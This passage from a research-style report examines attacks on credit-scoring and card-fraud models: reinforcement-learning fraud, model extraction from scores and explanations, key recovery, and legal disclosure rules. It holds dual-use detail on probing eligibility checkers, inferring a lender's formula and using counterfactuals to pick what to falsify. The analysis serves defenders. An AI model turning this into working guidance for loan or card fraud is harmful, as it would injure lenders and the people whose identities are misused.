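FRAUD-RLA, Lunghi and colleagues' attack on card-fraud detection, needs neither a surrogate nor past payments. It uses reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for an accepted payment and 0 for a blocked one. Over many payments, the attack shifts towards values that have worked and learns which values work well together. For example, a large amount may be normal in a luxury shop but suspicious elsewhere.

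Most attacks in the literature assume that the attacker can make practice queries before the real attempt. Lunghi and colleagues rule these out, because every query in their setting is a real payment with a real card. The fraudster therefore has to balance trying new values against repeating ones that already work, and has only until the cards run out or the bank updates its model.

The most informative tests used simulated payments from a generator that keeps the meaning of each feature, so the researchers could deny the attacker access to the aggregate features of the customer, the terminal or both. The target was a random forest or a neural network, combined with a rule that blocked any payment with a feature among the most extreme 10% of values.

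A simpler attack, run for comparison, imitates genuine payments. It fits a statistical distribution to 1,000 genuine payments and draws the features the fraudster controls from that distribution. Using the whole training set instead brought almost no improvement. The table shows the best of several versions of this attack, although a fraudster wouldn't know in advance which version that was. The figures for FRAUD-RLA are averages over all attempts so far, so where the average was still rising at the end, the success rate at that point was higher than the figure shown.

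| Aggregates the attacker can set | Forest, first 300 | Forest, first 4,000 | Forest, imitation | Network, first 300 | Network, first 4,000 | Network, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and terminal | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Customer only | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Terminal only | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.33 |

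When the attacker lost control of both groups of aggregates, the success rate against the forest fell from 0.75 to 0.28. Losing the customer aggregates alone made almost no difference, while losing the terminal aggregates alone lowered the rate to 0.53. Even 0.28 overstates the attack's effect, because the forest missed 18% of ordinary frauds in the test data, and so some payments would have got through even if the attacker had learned nothing.

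The row in which the attacker controls everything is a theoretical extreme, because it lets the attacker write any value into a card's spending history, which no fraudster can do with a single payment. The last row is closer to what a thief with a cloned card can do.

FRAUD-RLA, however, did better against the neural network with no control over the aggregates (0.97) than with full control (0.89). This may be because it had fewer values to learn and fewer chances to trigger the rule about extreme values. Keeping the aggregates out of the attacker's control gave this network no protection against FRAUD-RLA, although it stopped most of the imitation attacks.

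The ordinary test results gave no sign of this. The forest and the network both had an accuracy of 0.89 and caught 82% and 81% of ordinary frauds respectively, so a company choosing between them on these numbers could reasonably have picked either.

#### Control or knowledge

Lunghi and colleagues tested two versions of each setting, one in which the attacker could see the aggregates but not change them, and one in which the aggregates were hidden as well. Against the forest, when the attacker could change neither group of aggregates, both versions gave the same results to two decimal places: 0.24 after 300 attempts, 0.25 after 1,000 and 0.28 after 4,000. The fall from 0.75 therefore came entirely from the attacker's inability to change the aggregates.

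This is the most direct experimental evidence here about hidden features, but it does not establish that hiding them is pointless. The researchers trace the result to their generator, which creates the customer and terminal features by independent processes, so an attacker who saw one group learned little of use about the others.

Lending may be different. In the invented example, the income a fraudster must state depends on the count v, so knowing v helps them choose a false figure even though they cannot change v.

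The tests on real card payments, which used the public Kaggle table of European transactions, slightly support this. The results below are for the forest.

| Visible but fixed | Hidden | First 300 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 0% | 50% | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 50% | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.48 | 0.69 |

When the attacker could not change three quarters of the features, the attack did somewhat better if more of them were visible. Lunghi and colleagues say more tests are needed to establish whether the effect is real. The success rate against the neural network stayed between 0.93 and 0.96 in every setting.

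Almost none of the columns in the Kaggle table can still be interpreted, so the researchers chose at random which ones the attacker could control. A column they treated as controllable may summarise a month of earlier payments, and one they treated as fixed may hold a value that a fraudster could easily set. The Kaggle results therefore show how the number of features the attacker can't control affects the attack, but not which features a bank should protect.

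#### Other limits of the simulation

The researchers balanced all their datasets so that frauds were as common as genuine payments, because the balance affects the classifier but doesn't directly affect FRAUD-RLA. A real system sees very few frauds among an enormous number of genuine payments and must avoid blocking too many genuine ones, so its threshold and errors could be quite different from those in the experiments.

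The rule about extreme values is also much cruder than the expert rules that banks combine with their models. It blocks some attacks that a real system would allow, and it may allow others that an experienced investigator's rules would block. It could also stop many genuine payments.

The simulation uses new values for the known and unknown features in each attempt, so a failed payment has no effect on the next one. In a real pipeline, repeated attempts with the same card or at the same terminal would raise the counts that the model uses. The same side effect defeated the second loan application in the invented case. A fraudster with many cards could avoid much of it, but an applicant who borrows in their own name couldn't.

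Lunghi and colleagues used the same attack settings for every dataset and target, so their results may understate what a fraudster with time to tune the attack could achieve.

### Systems in use

The experiments so far used models in a laboratory, even when the model came from a real bank. But Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, 2021) also submitted altered transactions to a fraud-detection system in production.

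The method was first developed on the German Credit dataset, a public table of 1,000 loan applications with 20 features, 700 accepted and 300 refused. The target was a model built with XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. Three existing attacks had a success rate of 0% in their original form because they stopped once the risk fell below 0.5, a common threshold for image models. This model accepted only applications with a risk below 0.192, so it still refused the altered applications.

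With the right threshold, all three attacks succeeded every time, even when the researchers required realistic values and fixed four features: credit history, age, personal status and sex, and the presence of other debtors or guarantors. The researchers also assumed that a human reviewer would look at only 10 of the 20 features, and steered the attacks away from those. For one attack, this reduced the number of changes to reviewed features across all the applications from 592 to 214.

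In one case, changing the recorded status of the applicant's checking account alone lowered the predicted risk from 0.275 to 0.127. If the applicant banks with the lender, the lender already has the true value and the change would achieve nothing. Many of the attacks behind the 100% figure have the same limitation. The experiment lets attacks change 16 of the 20 features freely, without verification, and query the target model as they run.

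The model was also deliberately strict, but this did not protect it against the attacks. At its threshold, it caught 95.2% of the applications in the validation data that should have been refused, though fewer than half of its refusals were correct. Its accuracy was 60%, below the 70% that a lender would get by accepting everyone in the dataset.

The test on the production system was harder for the attacker. The researchers trained a surrogate model, used it to prepare 44 altered versions of fraudulent transactions, and submitted them to the real system.

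| Outcome | Transactions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 44 | 100% |
| Lower risk score than the original | 35 | 80% |
| Accepted automatically | 6 | 13.6% |

The six accepted transactions avoided human review. The other figure shows that the surrogate usually found the right direction but not a large enough change. Cartella and colleagues planned to aim for a lower risk score in future work, to leave more room for differences between the surrogate and the target.

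With only 44 submissions, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 6% to 27%, if the submissions behaved like independent trials. The researchers don't say how many of the 44 the system would have accepted unaltered. For confidentiality, they disclose nothing about the business, the features or the surrogate's quality.

The study assumes that the attacker has the training data, which few outsiders would. Cartella and colleagues justify this with the principle that each layer of a system should be secure even if another fails. An ordinary fraudster without the data would probably achieve less than 13.6%. On the other hand, the researchers prepared each transaction elsewhere before submitting it and did not use refusals to improve later attempts, which a patient fraudster could do.

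The published details are not enough to determine how much of the drop from 100% to 13.6% came from hidden features. The production system may have computed features that the surrogate lacked, but it also had a different model and different data from the laboratory target, and the attacker could not query it during the search.

#### Attacks with a transaction history

Carminati and co-authors attacked BankSealer, a realistic fraud-detection engine for banks, in two studies. According to Lunghi and colleagues, the attacker in these studies, unlike in most others, produces raw transactions, which the engine then aggregates and evaluates. The attack therefore has to work after the pipeline has recomputed every feature, as a real attack would.

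To prepare, the attacker could model genuine customers from an existing set of transactions and generate a sequence of frauds that blends in with their habits. Alternatively, the attacker could train a surrogate on transactions, even old ones or ones from a different bank, if their patterns were similar enough to those in the engine's training data.

Both approaches also rely on malware to read the victim's past transactions. A person who borrows in their own name or a fraud group that ran the accounts itself already has that history, so the BankSealer assumptions fit these attackers better than the FRAUD-RLA assumptions do.

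### How many attempts an attacker needs

These experiments also differ in how often the attacker could consult the target, which matters a great deal in lending.

| Experiment | Response from the target | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| CoEvA2 on the overdraft model | Class probabilities | Up to 400,000 candidates for each request |
| MOEVA on Lending Club loans | Class probabilities | 2,500 to 40,000 for each loan |
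| FRAUD-RLA | Accepted or blocked | Up to 4,000 payments in total |
| Production system, 2021 | Not used to improve the attack | 44 transactions in total |

CoEvA2 evaluates 40 candidates in each of 10,000 rounds, so an attack on a single request could need about 400,000 evaluations. By the time of the study, the bank's system had processed only slightly more requests than that in 30 months. Ghamizi and colleagues observed that the successful searches satisfied the constraints and reached the maximum amount within about 200 rounds. That is still 8,000 candidates, and a customer who submitted 8,000 overdraft requests would attract attention.

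More queries don't always make an attack more effective. In the Lending Club tests of *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, 2,500 queries per loan reduced RLN's robust accuracy from 68.1% to 1.7%, but with 40,000 queries it was 7.6%. With the same increase in queries, TabTransformer's robust accuracy fell from 25.8% to 17.9%, while VIME's rose from 28.1% to 33.2%. The number of queries a lender could realistically prevent is therefore far below the range this study explored.

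A bank that tests its own model can make all these queries in private, which is a good reason to run such searches as a worst case. An outside applicant cannot, because each query is an application that takes time, may require documents and can leave a record. In the invented lender's formula, every recorded application adds 0.1 to the risk, so ten recorded failures add 1.0, nearly the approval threshold of 1.15.

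Card fraud allows more attempts, but in the threat model of Lunghi and colleagues, a blocked payment also means a blocked card. When FRAUD-RLA controlled neither group of aggregates, its average success rate against the forest over its first 300 payments was 0.24, or about 72 accepted payments and 228 blocked ones. Against the neural network, about 240 were accepted and 60 blocked, so the choice of model has a large effect on how many cards a fraudster must be willing to lose.

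An attacker who can submit only one or two applications has to search for a successful one on a surrogate model. On the Lending Club data this worked for more than half of the correct refusals, but the surrogate had every feature that the target used. The production test had a success rate of 13.6% under conditions that outsiders cannot inspect. A loan applicant whose surrogate lacks the lender's hidden features would be worse off than the attacker in the Lending Club tests, but none of these experiments measures by how much.

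## How hidden features can be inferred or disclosed

An attacker who knows none of the engineered features can still search by trial and error for an application that the lender will approve. Each query runs the lender's own pipeline, so the attacker can use the pipeline without seeing inside it and, with enough queries, can find answers that work.

Suppose the invented lender has an online eligibility checker that returns yes or no and does not record the check as an application. The applicant who was refused 12,000 over 24 months uses it to find the largest amount the lender would approve over the same term. The applicant first tries 6,000, the middle of the range from 0 to 12,000, and gets a yes. The next tries are 9,000 (yes), 10,500 (yes) and 11,250 (no), each halving the remaining range. After seven answers, the applicant knows that the limit is between 10,969 and 11,063. The true limit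 is about 11,053. Because this limit already reflects the peer median in feature *a*, the applicant can find it without knowing that *a* exists.

The result applies only to this person at this time. A borrower with the same finances but three recent applications instead of one would have a limit of about 7,260, and no one could infer that from the seven answers.

### What limits queries, and what relaxes the limits

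Without the checker, the search would mislead the applicant, because each recorded application raises v, which lowers the limit by about 1,900. If the applicant asks for 6,000 after the first refusal, the lender approves it. If the applicant turns that offer down and asks for 9,000, the lender refuses, because the limit has fallen to about 7,260. The applicant would conclude that 9,000 is too much, although the lender would have approved that amount on the second application.

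Identity checks make it hard for an attacker to start again with a clean record. Each new name requires another verified identity with a different history, so answers obtained under one name may not apply to another. Slow decisions also hinder the search. If the lender asks for payslips and takes a week to decide, twenty queries take twenty weeks, and a lender that revises its model every quarter may replace it before the search ends.

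Several ordinary services weaken these limits. Many lenders and comparison websites offer eligibility checks that other lenders cannot see and that do not count as applications. These checks let borrowers shop around without harming their credit records, but they also provide nearly free queries. A check may use less data than the final decision, so its answers may only approximate that decision. Brokers routinely submit many applications, so a lender cannot treat volume alone as suspicious. Borrowers can also pool their results, for example by posting their income, the amount they requested and the outcome on a forum.

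The content of each answer matters as much as the number of answers. A yes or no shows which side of the threshold an application falls on, while a score also shows how far away it is. Hashemi and Fathi give a typical conversion between a model's output and a credit score. In their example, a score of 600 means 20 good borrowers for every bad one, and each extra 15 points doubles that ratio. A score of 615 therefore means 40 to 1, or a default probability of about 2.4%. Anyone who knows the scale can convert a displayed score back into the model's probability.

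### Working out a formula from scores

If the invented lender's checker displayed the risk score, someone who guessed that the ratio r matters could work out most of the formula from three queries.

| Query | r | Amount | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 over 24 months, income 3,000 | 0.40 | 12,000 | 1.20 |
| 12,000 over 24 months, income 4,000 | 0.30 | 12,000 | 1.00 |
| 6,000 over 12 months, income 3,000 | 0.40 | 6,000 | 1.05 |

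Raising the stated income lowers r by 0.10 and the score by 0.20, so the weight on r is 2. Halving both the amount and the term keeps the instalment at 500 and r at 0.40, but the score falls by 0.15, so something else in the model must depend on the amount, adding 0.025 for every 1,000 requested. Subtracting both effects from 1.20 leaves 0.10.

The attacker can now predict the score for any amount, term and income, and a fourth query would test the guess about r. The attacker still does not know the peer median, because a weight of 0.25 with a median of 10,000 gives the same scores as a weight of 0.5 with a median of 20,000. The attacker does not need to tell these apart until the median changes. The remaining 0.10 comes from v, but the attacker cannot tell from the scores alone whether it is a constant that applies to everyone.

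Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used the same kind of reasoning to copy models from commercial services. This is model extraction, which means using a model's answers to build a copy that behaves like it. A logistic regression with d features has d weights and a constant, and returns the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)).

Each query gives one linear equation in the d unknown weights w and the constant β, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for them. On the two-class datasets in the study, this took 41 queries on average and 113 at most.

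In that attack, the attacker sends the model a feature vector directly. Tramèr and colleagues also consider indirect queries, where the attacker submits raw inputs and software extracts the features by an unknown method. A loan applicant can make only indirect queries.

#### Amazon's feature extraction

The test of indirect queries used Amazon's machine-learning service, which only partly documented its feature extraction. By default, the service turned each categorical column into a set of yes-or-no features. It also divided the range of each numeric column into bins that held equal numbers of training values, and replaced each number with its bin. The attacker knew which raw inputs the service accepted but not the boundaries of the bins.

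Each bin has its own weight in the model, so the output jumps when an input crosses from one bin to the next. Tramèr and colleagues varied one input at a time across its range, found the values where the output jumped, and applied the same binning on their own computer. They could then solve for the weights as before. The query counts below include both finding the bin boundaries and solving for the weights.

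| Data | Feature extraction to recover | Queries | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points in two circles | Bins | 278 | $0.03 |
| Measurements of iris flowers | Bins | 644 | $0.07 |
| Census records, used to predict income | Bins and categories | 1,485 | $0.15 |

In all three cases, the copy agreed with the original on every input tested. The documentation did not mention how the service encoded categories or handled missing inputs, so Tramèr and colleagues guessed, extracted a model based on that guess and checked whether it matched the original. They attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts.

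This result is relevant to lending because the bin edges are statistics of the training data, and in a credit model they would come from other people's incomes and debts. Private records can therefore leak through a pipeline that uses them to compute fixed numbers applied to everyone.

But the service also made the attack unusually easy. It returned precise probabilities and accepted queries with most of the inputs missing, which let the attacker study one feature at a time. Incomplete queries also helped Tramèr and colleagues copy a decision tree for the German Credit loans, which they had set up on another service, BigML. They copied the tree exactly with 1,150 queries when they could leave inputs blank, compared with 1,722 when they could not. They began by reading the number, type and range of the features in BigML's public gallery. A lender publishes no such list, and its form usually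 rejects blanks.

Hiding the probabilities slows extraction but does not stop it. When linear models returned only a class, an older attack needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations did. Another method repeatedly trained a copy of the model and queried the target on the inputs where the copy was least certain. After 827 queries on average, the copy agreed with the target on over 99% of tested inputs. This method worked about as well when the service encoded the categories itself, though Tramèr and colleagues left a full study of this case for later.

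Their experiments did not test features that combine several inputs, such as r, though they believed these would also be easy to recover. This is the most relevant case for lending, because a lender's pipeline consists largely of such features.

### What ignorance of the pipeline costs

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that an attacker on an image classifier has reason to learn how the pipeline works, even though every query runs it anyway. Their attacker could submit any picture and saw only the label. A standard attack needed an average distortion of 3.7 to fool the classifier alone, but 28.5 when software resized or compressed each picture first. Tuning the attack and running it for longer did not close the gap.

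Query-based attacks try many slightly different inputs and learn from the differences in the model's answers. Preprocessing often turns several of those inputs into the same picture, so the answers are identical and the queries are wasted. For example, if the software crops a picture from 256 × 256 pixels to 224 × 224, any change to the border disappears. Attacks that ignored the cropping produced distortions 8–16% larger than attacks that accounted for it, roughly the share they had put into the discarded border.

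If a lender groups incomes into bands of 500, an applicant who tries 3,010, then 3,020, then 3,030 gets the same result each time. Someone who knows the bands tries only one value in each.

Sitawarin and colleagues then removed most of the disadvantage by identifying the preprocessing first. A few hundred queries were often enough to identify which common steps a system used, and an attacker can reuse the result for every later image. Attacks adapted to those steps did as well as attacks on a classifier without preprocessing. Even the least efficient adapted attack outperformed every attack that ignored the preprocessing.

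The finding that uninformed search wastes queries probably applies to lenders too, since their pipelines also round, band and cap inputs. Identifying the hidden steps may be harder than it is for image systems. Image software mostly uses a few standard operations, so an attacker can work through a list of candidates, whereas a lender's analysts may have invented their features. A lender may also give a different answer when the same application is submitted again, as the invented applicant found, while an image system always gives the same answer for the same picture.

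### Detectors with a secret key

Some designers have deliberately hidden part of the feature extraction. Mrdovic and Drazenovic (2010) proposed *KIDS*, a detector for network attacks that splits each packet's content into words and learns which words are normal. Attackers can evade such a detector by imitating normal traffic, so KIDS uses a secret key to choose where to split the content. An attacker who knows the method but not the key can't tell which words the detector will find.

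Other researchers later recovered the key with a small number of queries, provided that they could get feedback on them. For example, an attacker can put one candidate character between two words that are common in normal traffic. If that character is a separator under the key, the detector finds two familiar words; otherwise, it finds one long unfamiliar word and the anomaly score rises. An attacker who sees the score can therefore test one character with each query, and there are only 256 possible byte values to test.

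*Randomized anagram revisited* describes a similar attack on Anagram, a detector that can process packets with a secret mask. An adversary who could submit chosen inputs for a short time recovered the mask. Knowing the mask made evasion easier than if the detector had used none.

Both secrets were short and the same for all traffic. The closest equivalent in lending is a pipeline setting that applies to every customer, such as the 90-day window for counting applications.

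### Aggregates built from private records

The invented lender's hidden quantities differ in how much a series of queries can reveal about them.

| Hidden quantity | Same for every applicant? | What queries can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the window for v | Yes | The length, after a long wait or by comparing several people |
| Peer median in *a* | Yes, for applicants in the same peer group | Its combined effect with the weight, until the median changes |
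| A stranger's current v | No | Its effect on that person's score, at the price of a query in that person's name |
| A bank's internal risk grade | No | Part of an unexplained difference between customers |

An applicant could find the length of the window by making one recorded application and then checking the displayed score every day. The score would fall by 0.1 on the day the application dropped out of the window. This takes 90 days, and checking more than once a day would not make it faster. A broker could save time by comparing clients who last applied 30, 60, 85 and 95 days ago, but these clients also differ in income, debts and other factors that affect their scores.

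In the published experiments, the attacker could vary one input while holding the rest constant. Nobody can do that with another person's payment history, and people can change their own only slowly. The experiments therefore support the claim that queries can reveal formulas and shared constants, but offer little evidence that queries can reveal the private values that go into an aggregate.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

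Attackers don't have to infer everything about the hidden features, because the law requires lenders to disclose some of it. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives rejected applicants the right to know the reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the specific, principal reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. If it used a scoring system, the reasons must come from the factors that the system actually scored.

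The official commentary on the regulation limits how much this reveals. It says that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against them. For example, the lender can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. In the invented case, a notice might list "number of recent applications". The applicant would learn that the lender counts applications and could easily guess that more applications count against them, but would not learn the time window, the feature's weight or their current count.

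One notice lists only the factors that mattered most for one person, but a broker who collects notices from a hundred clients will see most of the important factors. How often each factor appears is a rough guide to its weight.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on how these duties apply to modern models. Circular 2022-03 stated that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. Circular 2023-03 added that a lender can't tick the nearest reason on the regulation's sample form if it isn't the real one. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the Bureau's grounds include that such guidance is non-binding and creates no substantive rights. The withdrawal did not repeal Regulation B, so lenders still owe specific reasons, but they now have less official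 guidance on what counts as specific when the model uses an unusual feature.

### Explanations and trade secrets in the European Union

EU law can require more disclosure. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be such a decision. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, this applies when a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into a contract.

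The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what information the person must then receive. A mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her credit standing as insufficient. The agency told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and the information it sent her showed a very good credit standing, which did not fit the refusal. It regarded further details as trade secrets. According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, these included the calculation logic and the exact data sources.

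A court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what the agency had to disclose. The expert's list would have given away nearly everything about the features:

- the personal data used for each factor;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of the scores the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

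The CJEU required less than this. It held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to see which of their personal data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy that duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court's reason is that an ordinary person could not use the formula, not that the agency may keep it secret.

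If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret. A lender therefore can't be sure that a formula will stay hidden just because it calls the formula a trade secret.

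According to the judgment, the right of access also covers personal data the company generated itself, such as a credit profile. By the same reasoning, it might extend to an applicant's own v or risk grade, although the CJEU did not discuss individual engineered features. The court also suggested that, for this kind of profiling, it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

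The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and adds duties for them, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The December 2027 date applies to credit scoring. Much of the required detail, such as technical documentation and instructions for use, goes to authorities and to the lenders using a system, so applicants never see it. Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, where other EU law does not already provide one.

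| Disclosure to the applicant | Names of factors | Direction | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons under Regulation B | The principal ones | Not required, often obvious | No |
| Explanation under the GDPR after the 2025 ruling | The personal data used | Yes, if it describes a change that would alter the result | Not required |
| The Vienna expert's list | All | Yes | Yes, with the intervals |
| Explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act | The main elements of the decision | Depends on the explanation | Not required |

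### Extracting a model from explanations

The CJEU's suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation, which describes a similar case that would have received a different decision. In Hashemi and Fathi's example, an applicant with a credit score of 700 would have scored 780 with an income of $85,000 and five years of credit history. They produce such explanations with the same search they use for their attack, so a dishonest applicant can use one as a list of what to falsify.

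Counterfactuals can also help an attacker copy the model as a whole. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) tests an attacker who submits records and receives a prediction and one or more counterfactuals for each, then trains a surrogate model on the records and counterfactuals together. Each record comes with at least one example of the opposite class, so the training data contain plenty of both classes. The counterfactuals also tend to lie close to the model's decision boundary, where examples are most informative.

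Aïvodji and colleagues measure success by fidelity, the share of a reference set X on which the surrogate S and the target B agree:

Fid(S) = (1/|X|) · Σ 1[S(x) = B(x)].

They tested three public datasets, on income, criminal reoffending and credit default, and reported high fidelity even with few queries. They varied whether the attacker knew the distribution of the training data and the type of model, but always assumed that the attacker understood the task as well as its designer. The surrogate also used the target's columns, which a lender's applicant would not have.

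*DualCF* (2022) improves on this attack. A counterfactual usually lies just across the boundary, while the original record may be far from it on the other side, so the surrogate tends to place the boundary too close to the original record. In DualCF, the attacker also requests a counterfactual of the counterfactual, which gives a close pair of points on opposite sides of the boundary. This achieved high fidelity with far fewer queries. The paper's suggested countermeasures include monitoring for malicious queries and giving explanations in one direction only. Lenders mostly explain only refusals already, since approved applicants rarely ask what would have led to a refusal.

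In the invented case, the lender might give two counterfactuals: it would have approved the original request with an income just above 3,200, or with an amount just below 11,053. Both cases lie on the approval boundary, so their risk scores are equal. The first has r = 0.375 and an amount of 12,000, while the second has r = 0.387 and an amount of 11,053. Someone who guesses that the model adds up weighted features can calculate that reducing r by 0.01 lowers the risk score as much as reducing the loan by about 800, apart from the amount's effect on r. With only yes-or-no answers, they would need two separate searches to learn this.

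How the lender words the explanation also affects what it discloses. "You would have been approved for 11,000" refers only to a raw input and reveals no engineered feature. "You would have been approved with no applications in the last 90 days instead of one" reveals that v exists, how the lender defines it and its current value. Both statements are true for this applicant, but the second may be more useful to an honest borrower, who can wait instead of borrowing less.

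A lender's explanations still come much more slowly than those in the experiments. Each one follows a decision about a real person, and the GDPR refers to people exercising their right of access "at reasonable intervals". An automatic tool that lets visitors change their answers and immediately see new explanations would remove the protection this slow pace provides.

### Pooled records and OpenSCHUFA

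People can pool the small amounts of information they each receive. In 2018, AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany started OpenSCHUFA, a project that asked people to request their own records from SCHUFA and donate them for analysis. The project aimed to open a secret score to public scrutiny, but anyone who could persuade enough people to take part could use the same method for fraud.

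Several thousand people donated their credit records. Journalists who analysed them found that some people had poor scores even though their records contained no negative entries, which raised reasonable questions about the scoring. The project did not recover the scoring formula.

The kind of data explains much of this. The donated reports showed stored records and finished scores, but not the engineered features in between. The donors were volunteers, so they were not a representative sample, and each report showed one person at one time. Tramèr and colleagues needed fewer than 1,500 queries for Amazon's census model because they chose every input and could change one at a time. A broker with access to an eligibility checker can do something similar by entering the same client twice with different loan amounts.

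## Whether secrecy counts as protection

Most security researchers would not count hidden features as a defence in themselves. They would cite Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from 1883 and holds that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. A lender could conclude otherwise from OpenSCHUFA, whose donors never recovered SCHUFA's formula.

In the 19th century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Relying on the enemy's ignorance of the design is known, usually as a criticism, as security through obscurity. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defender can keep the method of a defence secret, even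 from an attacker with only black-box access. A defender may keep a small amount of information secret, but it should generally have two properties:

- It is easy to replace, so that the defender can quickly generate a new secret if the old one leaks.
- It is nonextractable, meaning that an attacker who queries the system learns nothing about it.

A defence that draws fresh random numbers for every input passes both tests, but one that adds the same random vector to every output fails the second, because an attacker can subtract the expected output from the observed one to recover the vector.

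*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which describes attacks on seven published defences, states that a convincing threat model must at least assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. It allows some other aspects of a defence to stay secret. Carlini and colleagues add that most research assumes, without saying so, that the attacker has direct access to the model's input features, although in fields such as malware detection these can be hard to reverse-engineer. Features used in lending can be hard to reverse-engineer too, but that difficulty is weaker protection than a good cryptographic key.

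### Comparing a pipeline with a key

*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes preprocessing that transforms each image with a key. The transformation method is public, and only the key is secret. If the key leaks, the owner picks another and retrains the model.

Suppose a former employee of the invented lender reveals that v counts applications over 90 days. The lender could switch to 60 days and retrain, but the attacker would still know that recent applications count against them, and would only have to guess among a few plausible windows, such as 30, 60, 120 or 180 days. By comparison, a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, which all work equally well. The feature also has to predict repayment, so if 90 days was the best window, changing it makes the model slightly worse.

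Replacement also takes time. Even a lender that revises its model every quarter could go on using a leaked formula for three months.

Far more people know a feature pipeline than would normally know a secret key. Analysts design the features, engineers build them, and others test and audit them. Some of these people work for outside suppliers, and some have since left for competitors. Visiting researchers may know the features too, as Ghamizi and colleagues did at the Luxembourg bank. No published figures show how many people know a typical lender's features, but a lender can count the people who know its own.

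The table applies the tests to four things that the invented lender might hope to keep secret.

| Secret | Replacement after a leak | What queries reveal | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula for v | Possible, but with few good alternatives | The formula, slowly | Staff past and present, perhaps suppliers |
| The model's weights | By retraining, though similar data give similar weights | A close approximation, given enough queries | Fewer people |
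| The peer median | Changes as new loans come in | Its combined effect with the weight | Anyone with access to the loan records |
| A particular person's v | Impossible, but the count changes with time | Its effect, at the price of an application in that person's name | That person, the bureau and some lenders |

A person's v is a different kind of secret from the other three. Nobody can issue a new credit history to someone whose records have leaked, so v fails the first of the two tests badly. But a leak of the lender's software doesn't expose v, and learning one person's v reveals nothing about anyone else's.

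### The argument from scale

The best argument for counting hidden values as protection is that they are hard to steal at scale, and Lunghi and colleagues base their threat model on it. Fraudsters need many successful payments from a limited supply of cards, so anything that requires separate effort for each card limits the damage.

The argument depends on whether the attacker pays for a secret once or again for every target. Let F be the one-off cost of obtaining it, h the extra cost for each target, and b the extra gain it brings for each target. Over n targets, the secret is worth obtaining if

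n(b − h) > F.

Suppose that bribing an employee for the formula costs 20,000 and that knowing the formula adds 40 to the expected takings from each card. The bribe pays for itself after 500 cards. Now suppose that reading a card's payment history also adds 40 but requires malware costing 60 per victim. The fraudster loses 20 on every card, however many there are. Stealing the formula therefore becomes more worthwhile as the operation grows, but the cost of reading each private history stays the same.

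This supports treating formulas as known and card histories as unknown, as Lunghi and colleagues do. It gives less support to their assumption that the weights stay secret, since a fraudster would need to obtain the weights only once per retraining.

The argument is also weaker for loans than for card payments, because a single loan is worth much more. If a history costs 60 to obtain and raises the chance of getting a fraudulent loan of 12,000 by one percentage point, it is worth 120 on average, so a thief may be willing to research each victim separately. The cost per victim could also fall sharply if someone broke into a credit bureau and copied thousands of histories at once.

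Keeping a value secret also does not always matter. In Lunghi and colleagues' simulated payments, an attacker who could see the aggregates but not change them did no better against the random forest than one who could do neither. A lender that relies on the argument from scale should check whether knowing the hidden values would help an attacker.

### People who adjust to a rule

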